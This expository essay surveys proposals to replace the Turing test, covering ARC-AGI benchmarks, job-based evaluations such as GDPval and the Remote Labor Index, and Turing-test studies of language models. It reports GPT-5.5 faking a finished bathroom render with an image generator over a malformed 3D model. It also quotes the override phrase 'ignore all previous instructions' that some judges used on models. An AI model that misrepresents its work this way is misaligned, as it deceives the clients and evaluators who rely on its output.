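Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. A program can store a text in less space if it can predict what comes next, which takes knowledge of language and the world, so the number of bits it needs per character is a measure of that knowledge. In 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people would need about 1. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies a person might give, so it could also pass a Turing test. Unlike a pass/fail verdict, a compression score would also show how far a program fell short. Legg and Hutter were not sure that a good compressor would make a good general-purpose AI, but language models, which learn by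 predicting text, have since greatly weakened that doubt.

### A collection of special-purpose programs

The simplest battery would be the tests that psychologists already give to people. Selmer Bringsjord, who also helped devise the Lovelace test, proposed this in 2003 with Bettina Schimanski. In their view, a machine counts as intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every such test that psychologists have validated.

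Legg and Hutter object that these tests rely on an assumption that may not hold for computers. When a person does well on number sequences and verbal analogies, we can assume that their ability extends beyond those two kinds of question. But programmers could write one algorithm for shapes, another for sequences and a third for analogies, and the combined program might get a respectable IQ score while being next to useless at anything else. MIRI's Kludge AI is a larger version of such a program. Adding more kinds of question would make this harder, but the designers would then have to decide which kinds to add, and using established tests was meant to solve that problem.

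A machine can be built to pass a test without having general intelligence, just as a city could pass Dennett's test of a great city by acquiring only the few things the test checks for. This is easier with a battery than with a good judge. Block's lookup table had to cover anything a judge might say, but a table for 1,000 fixed questions needs only 1,000 entries. A battery therefore tests general intelligence only if its questions are new to the machine and its builders.

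Chollet designed ARC with this in mind. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early, and the organisers keep some of the puzzles private.

Even so, small specialised systems have done quite well on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests and an annual contest, gave its top 2025 paper award to a network with about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The network is tiny compared with a language model and can't hold a conversation, but it solved about 45 per cent of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winner, which trained only on the puzzle it was solving, managed 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. These systems had to solve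 unfamiliar puzzles, so they were not just looking up stored answers. But their scores show skill at only one kind of puzzle, so 45 per cent does not mean nearly half of general intelligence.

### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues propose a broader battery. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of their mental abilities. They choose which abilities to test using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. The theory places broad abilities under general intelligence and many narrow ones under those.

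The battery tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The first published scores, from October 2025, were 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
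| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures are out of date, since OpenAI has released several newer models, but they show what a battery can reveal. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the name of somebody it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They also warn that a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that can read a very long text at once can be given its old conversations to reread, which looks like long-term memory but becomes expensive and stops working over days or weeks.

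The total depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues say are one reasonable choice among many. GPT-5's score would be 66 per cent if the first three abilities in the table counted double, and 50 per cent if the three kinds of memory counted double instead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total, because a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 per cent despite having a kind of amnesia.

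Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, go further and propose a profile of five separate scores with no total for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The scores measure how well an agent responds to context, keeps track of earlier information, combines its tools, changes its plan after feedback and monitors its own work. Two agents may complete the same number of tasks but fail for different reasons, and Upreti and colleagues expect the profiles to predict which failures each agent will have in use. They have not yet tested this, and they don't present the profile as a measure of general intelligence.

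### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The AGI score relies on people to grade the answers. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is fully automatic. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as whether it finishes. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained at the launch that the score for each level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the machine takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine scores 1 per cent, not 10. This makes it hard to score well by trying everything. A machine that uses fewer actions than the human gets no bonus.

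ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores close to zero, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the low scores were partly due to the test software. According to The Decoder, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With OpenAI's version, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

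ARC Prize replied that it kept comparisons fair by using one standard set-up without any company's special settings. It later began to publish results both with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The gap depends on how much reasoning the testers ask the model to do.

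| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site TNW, points out that the model scores 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the standard software and maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the scores came from different software. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

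The set-up can change which model scores higher. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the opposite order with the standard software, with Fable 5.2 at 81.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent.

The standard software gives every model the same conditions, which makes it better for comparing companies, but the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Contest entries raise the same problem, because they also combine a model with the software around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard for a system built on a freely available model, and attributes the result to many design, training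 and engineering choices, none of which was decisive on its own.

A fixed scoring rule removes disagreement between judges. People can still disagree about what to test, but the rule makes that disagreement much easier to investigate. OpenAI could change two settings, run the same games again and see exactly what difference the changes made, whereas a judge who has already met the machine can't repeat the test as if for the first time.

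### Do batteries win on every criterion?

McPherson's strongest claim is that scored batteries are more informative than pass/fail tests. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a pass/fail test with a threshold of 85 per cent, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would all have failed with the standard software, and the results would not have shown the rise from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent.

This advantage lasts only until machines reach the top of the scale. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list share the highest ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5 per cent, so that test can no longer separate them any better than a pass/fail result could. McPherson acknowledges that a battery's hardest tasks limit its range. ARC Prize is already on the third version of its test and, Faisal reports, plans a fourth for early 2027 that will focus on inventing new ideas. Updating the test is sensible, but a test that needs replacing every year or two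 is not "fundamental" in Legg and Hutter's sense.

Batteries aren't clearly freer of human bias either. The AGI score compares machines with well-educated adults by design, and its example questions are in English. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median human's number of actions as its standard. McPherson may be right that designers could choose tasks that favour no type of agent, but neither of these batteries is built from such tasks.

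His claims that batteries are objective, fully defined and need no human supervision fit ARC-AGI-3 but not the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone can grade a system by hand, that some of their tasks are described less precisely than others, and that different people may reach different totals. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions because companies can train their models on questions they have seen, whereas graders can switch to new ones. Making a battery less objective can therefore make it more valid.

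Automatic tests can be expensive. Running Astra at its maximum setting with the standard software cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus small bonuses, so the same money would have covered more than 200 sessions. Most of the $26,000 went to the model's computation, which a long human-judged test would also require, but the total still weakens the argument that testing is expensive because of the judges.

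On validity, McPherson argues that battery results correlate with performance in later tests and that the tasks can be new to the machine. Both are advantages over a test that consists of making one cup of coffee. But his two examples cover only abstract puzzles and primary school maths, and a machine could do well on both and still be unable to follow a story. The AGI score covers far more, but it deliberately leaves out physical skill, so a robot that would fail the coffee test could still score 100 per cent.

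The comparison is also uneven. McPherson judges single-task tests as people have proposed them, gaps included, but judges batteries largely by what a designer could achieve. He also counts Nilsson's employment test as a pass/fail test of one task, although its result is the percentage of all human jobs that machines can do, which is a graded measure over a very wide range of tasks.

Finally, anyone using a score to judge whether a machine has general intelligence must still decide what score, if any, is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100 per cent. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence. ARC Prize says that even a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The AGI Society, which promotes research on general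 intelligence, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test or a threshold. It adds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

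## The case for human judges who grade real work

A fixed scoring rule works when somebody can say in advance what counts as success. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, each game has a goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. Much paid work can't be scored this way. A client who commissions a logo may know a good one on sight but couldn't write a rule that accepts every good logo and rejects every bad one. People who take the middle position conclude that tests of general intelligence still need human judges. But they think the judges should decide whether a machine did a job well, rather than whether it seemed human, as in Turing's test.

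### Jobs instead of imitation

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, that machines with human-level intelligence would have to be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He therefore suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides list the two tests together and give sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI considered the employment test even more demanding than the robot college student test, which makes sense because a degree prepares a student for only a few of those jobs.

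In practice, employers or customers would have to judge each job separately. If they would accept a machine in 150 jobs out of 1,000, the result is 15 per cent. But a bundle of specialised programs like MIRI's Kludge AI could raise the percentage without being able to learn any new job. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The percentage is therefore evidence of general intelligence only if a single system does all the jobs counted.

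Nobody can test a machine on every job in the economy. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI test, which one judge could run. The test-taker, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it beforehand. For example, the judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

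Like Dennett, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ng wants the judge to be free to choose what to test, because he thinks companies at least indirectly tune their models to published sets of questions. But he rejects imitation as a test because he thinks the Loebner Prize showed that copying human typing errors may fool judges more effectively than intelligence does. The training period also suits Voss's emphasis on learning, because the judge watches the machine learn a new job.

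Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine must do or how many judges must agree. A machine that passed by working as a call-centre operator would have learned only one job, and another judge might have chosen a job it couldn't learn. Keeping the job secret beforehand makes a pass more impressive, but a convincing case would still need passes in several very different jobs. Part of Ng's aim is to correct hype, so he would welcome a contest that every machine failed. He says hype puts students off certain subjects and misleads executives about what AI will soon do.

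### GDPval

OpenAI has run something closer to Nilsson's test, though only for office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product, which gives the test its name. From those sectors they chose occupations that account for a large share of wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

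Human experts graded work on 220 of these tasks. Each expert works in the relevant occupation, reads the request and any attached files, and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges its work to be as good as the human professional's or better. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 per cent.

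In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since, so the score is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the judges' reasons are still informative. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its work, partly by looking at its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points. The judges were therefore grading presentation as well as content, as people in an office would.

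Any two experts gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. The comparison was also less blind than the experimenters wanted, because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its name.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that scores on a test like this need not reach a ceiling, as they have on ARC-AGI-1. Once models regularly beat the professionals, experts can compare the models' work with a stronger model's instead. The test would still distinguish between models, but the score would no longer show how they compare with people.

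### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI used a stricter standard. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete freelance projects, most of them from people who work through the website Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do it, and a professional's finished work. On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost about $630. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

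Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. Three judges look at each project and the majority decides. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving judges a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards. This finding is the best evidence for the claim that some work has no answer key.

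The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a project passed, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because the best system at the time passed only 2.5 per cent of projects. Two judges who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time, because both would fail nearly every project. The judges' comparisons of work by two AI systems are better evidence. They could choose either one or call it a tie, and they agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9 per cent of cases.

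The scores have risen very quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the figures Anthropic published in November.

| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
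| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise up to July came from changes to the set-up. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run, and each system had up to 24 hours and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised the work, and the system revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The later set-up is arguably fairer, since human freelancers check their work too, but the changes make the 2.5 per cent a poor baseline.

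The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its pass rate for older models matched the human judges' rate of about 3 per cent, then had it judge newer ones. The agent passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automatic judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good picture. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice this.

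The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress between human evaluations. It may also improve. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's mistakes to the same weakness with professional software that held back the models it was judging, and newer models complete far more of the projects.

### Work that passes a fixed test but not a human judge

Software is a good place to compare human judgement with automatic tests, because programmers routinely write such tests for their code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this comparison using SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models fix reported problems in real open-source software, and automatic tests determine whether they succeeded. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes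 go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To measure that strictness, METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore counted 68 per cent as 100 per cent, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. On this adjusted scale, models' pass rate on the automatic tests was about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate from maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

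Some rejections were about style, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults that the tests had missed, where the fix broke another part of the software or didn't solve the reported problem. A human judge therefore adds more than personal taste to an automatic result.

But these judges were an imperfect standard too, since they rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so the disagreements were probably mostly about finishing touches. The models also had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from late 2025, so the gap may have changed.

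Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this mistake in only one of the 27 problems it checked. That is a small sample, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so the mistake may be more common elsewhere.

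Partial credit can hide the same gap between a score and acceptable work, because a manager may have little use for work that meets only some of the requirements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

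### Usefulness and intelligence

Critics object that these tests measure how useful a machine is, not how intelligent it is. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who helped organise a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), wants researchers to find out what underlying ability a pass reveals, not just whether AI can pass a practical test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, argues that human-level ability may tell us little about usefulness, because a new technology often changes how people organise a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. A dishwasher, for example, is very useful, but it doesn't wash dishes the way people do and isn't intelligent.

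But the dishwasher does only one job. If we define general intelligence by performance, it means doing many kinds of unfamiliar work well. Koyejo's question is more pressing for people who think intelligence is a hidden trait, such as Spearman's general factor, which test results only indicate.

Mazeika and colleagues make a similar distinction using calculators. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been tailored to the test, could probably learn new jobs as they appeared. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the condition about tailoring, which is why 230 of the 240 projects are private.

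A low score on the Remote Labor Index is much weaker evidence against general intelligence than a high score is for it. A different specialist completed each kind of project in the index, and hardly anyone can design jewellery, draw floor plans, animate advertisements and mix audio to a professional standard. An excellent architect is generally intelligent but would fail most of the projects. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent is probably far higher than any one person could achieve. A score of 100 per cent would mean matching a large part of a labour market, while Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score compares a machine with one well-educated adult.

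AI systems can also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. At launch, 17.6 per cent of the AI systems' work had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. A client would be right to reject an empty file, but the rejection doesn't show whether the system understood the brief.

### The choice of jobs

In autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, although judges in both tests compared AI work with a professional's. A different system led each test, but the tasks probably explain most of the gap. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and take an expert seven hours on average. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take four times as long on average and include a lot of video, 3D modelling and design. The two results give very different impressions of how close machines were to doing human work.

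Both tests also leave out work that is hard to judge on a screen. Neither includes physical labour or work that depends on talking to people, which excludes the work of Nilsson's cleaner and most of his receptionist's. The Remote Labor Index also excludes teamwork and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories.

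Supporters can reply that these choices follow published rules, so others can dispute them or add the missing jobs. That is better than choosing a task because it seems to need intelligence. But wages and freelance listings show what people pay for, and a set of well-paid jobs may draw on the same few abilities.

A test of this kind needs a wide range of jobs, not just the hardest ones, because jobs that are hard for people aren't reliably hard for machines. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on the freelance projects that took professionals longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models still couldn't do it in July. Yet they needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

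### The cost of judging

Testing AI on more jobs requires more grading. In GDPval, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model could take a single expert about a year of full-time work, or less if the expert ranked several models' work at once. OpenAI built an automatic grader to save time. It agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

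Judging the Remote Labor Index is much quicker. Judges took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a project passed, so three verdicts on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* still calls this expensive and says it makes frequent testing difficult. But with a limit of $150 per project, running Fable 5 could also have cost up to $36,000. At that maximum, the judges would have cost more than the model only if they earned more than about $260 an hour.

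A more serious problem is that quick judging may become less accurate as machines improve. In eleven minutes, a judge can easily reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but may miss a wrong measurement in a good-looking floor plan, which a real client would discover when the furniture didn't fit. Mazeika and colleagues check every piece of AI work that passes, and they expect to need more experienced judges and more time as the work becomes more complex. Ng's judges would have several days, but they would have to invent a new job whenever details of the last one leaked.

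## How language models have done in Turing tests

Language models have passed several Turing tests since 2024 and failed others. The results are hard to compare because the experimenters tested different models, gave them different characters to play, allowed judges anything from one minute to more than an hour, and counted different results as a pass.

The first big trials used a two-party version, in which the judge chats with one partner and decides whether they are human. More than 1.5 million people played one such online game, *Human or Not?*, with two minutes per chat. Players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when their partner was a bot, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises a later controlled test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54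 per cent of games, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA in 22 per cent and real humans in 67 per cent.

It isn't obvious whether GPT-4 passed that test, because judges took it for human slightly more than half the time, but less often than they did real people. The three-party version avoids this problem because the judge has to choose between a human and a machine, so a machine as convincing as its human opponents would win half its games. It is also harder for the machine, since the judge can compare it with a real person.

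### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the 73 per cent win rate that made the argument over language models more urgent. Jones and Bergen had released the results of their five-minute tests a year earlier in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes before deciding which contestant was human and giving a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median chat had eight messages, so a judge typically sent each contestant about four.

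Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and things the human players would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA were weaker comparisons. All the machines delayed their replies, with longer delays for longer messages, so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

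| System | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it could answer far more questions. We can therefore infer little about a model's abilities from its win rate unless we also know its prompt.

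Jones and Bergen argue that the model still deserves credit for the pass. Every AI system needs instructions, and a model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no prompt. But the basic prompt told the models what the game was, and they still couldn't work out how to play it well. In the UC San Diego news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

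The students were better than the online workers at spotting each of the six systems. They may have had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human contestants and could ask about local slang or places to have lunch. Even so, when choosing between GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt and a fellow student, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human most of the time.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the contestants' day or jobs. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether a contestant was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although most of Turing's sample questions did this. Dennett's quick probe needs a judge who asks hard and varied questions, which few of these judges did.

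The most successful judges said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or told the contestants to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Few judges tried either tactic, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tactics worked or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models' training data includes so much writing about what it is like to be in love or feel the wind.

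Judges mostly based their verdicts on how contestants conversed. They cited writing style, such as a typo, in 27 per cent of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Many simply had a feeling. Verdicts were unusually accurate when judges chose a contestant as the human for *not* knowing something. A model may therefore have to withhold information to win, which is an odd requirement for a test of intelligence.

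### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is short for two chats, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per chat.

| System | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona prompt | 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 151 | 56% |
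| ELIZA | 95 | 17% |

Judges still couldn't pick out the human more often than chance when the opponent was GPT-5 or LLaMa. GPT-5's lead over the humans was barely statistically significant, and LLaMa's lead was not significant.

GPT-5 had a lower win rate among online workers than GPT-4.5 (59 per cent against 76), but the judges' extra time may not be the reason, because the model changed as well as the time limit. LLaMa is a better guide because it took part in both studies with the same kind of prompt. Its win rate among online workers fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. The original study also hints that time matters, because judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa, although there was no clear effect across all the systems together.

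### Why a pass is hard to prove

A machine passes this kind of test if judges can't tell it from a person. The organisers therefore have to show that there is no difference, which statisticians call confirming a null result. Ordinary significance tests are designed to detect a difference, such as judges doing better than guessing. If they don't detect one, the machine may be indistinguishable from a person, but the judges may also not have been trying, or there may have been too few games.

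Suppose judges can spot a certain machine 70 per cent of the time and the organisers run ten games. By the usual statistical standard, the judges would have to be right in at least nine games to show that they weren't guessing, and they would do that in only about 15 per cent of tests. If the organisers declare a pass whenever the judges fail to meet that standard, the machine will pass about 85 per cent of the time.

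In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the real person, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds (65 per cent), which is not significantly different from chance. In ten more rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author. Judges preferred the system in seven of them, which isn't significant either. A looser pass rule would have counted 13 out of 20 as a pass for the system, but Wellyanto and colleagues treat both results as merely suggestive.

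Running more games helps, and so does including a weak control, a machine that competent judges should catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as the control in their studies. If judges had been guessing at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won 23 per cent of the short ones and 17 per cent of the long ones. The judges could therefore tell some machines from people.

ELIZA is a very weak control, however. It can show that judges are able to tell some machines from humans, but not whether they can make finer distinctions. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think that ELIZA's score in the five-minute games was too high and points to a badly designed test. Jones and Bergen read the judges' explanations and found that many had mistaken ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, not because they were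 guessing.

GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on a null result. Its win rate was 73 per cent, which random guessing can't explain because guessing pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent. Rahimov and colleagues object that no machine should beat 50 per cent in a proper Turing test, because it can't be more human than a human. The objection has some merit, because judges who pick the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time are telling the two apart but mistaking which is which. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

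Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each contestant with their own idea of a person, and some real people fit that idea better than others. GPT-4.5 had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, while the human contestants had not. This explanation seems good, but it implies that GPT-4.5 was more convincing than the people it played against, not indistinguishable from them. LLaMa is a better example of a model that judges could not tell from a person, but its pass rests on a null result. It won 45 per cent of its 108 games with students, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the students' real ability to spot it could have been as high as 64 per cent.

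Even with a huge sample, a null result doesn't show whether there was no difference to find or the judges missed it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. A person had written one answer in each pair and a GPT model the other, and the judges couldn't ask either of them questions. The judges beat chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but by less against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typos could separate the human answers from GPT-5's with about 92 per cent accuracy, so most of the evidence was still in the text but the judges weren't using it.

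When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, it did much better than the human judges. A pass therefore depends on what particular judges noticed, and a better judge might have noticed more. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games into a test for AI judges, so researchers can now look for better judges of those games too.

### A test without a time limit

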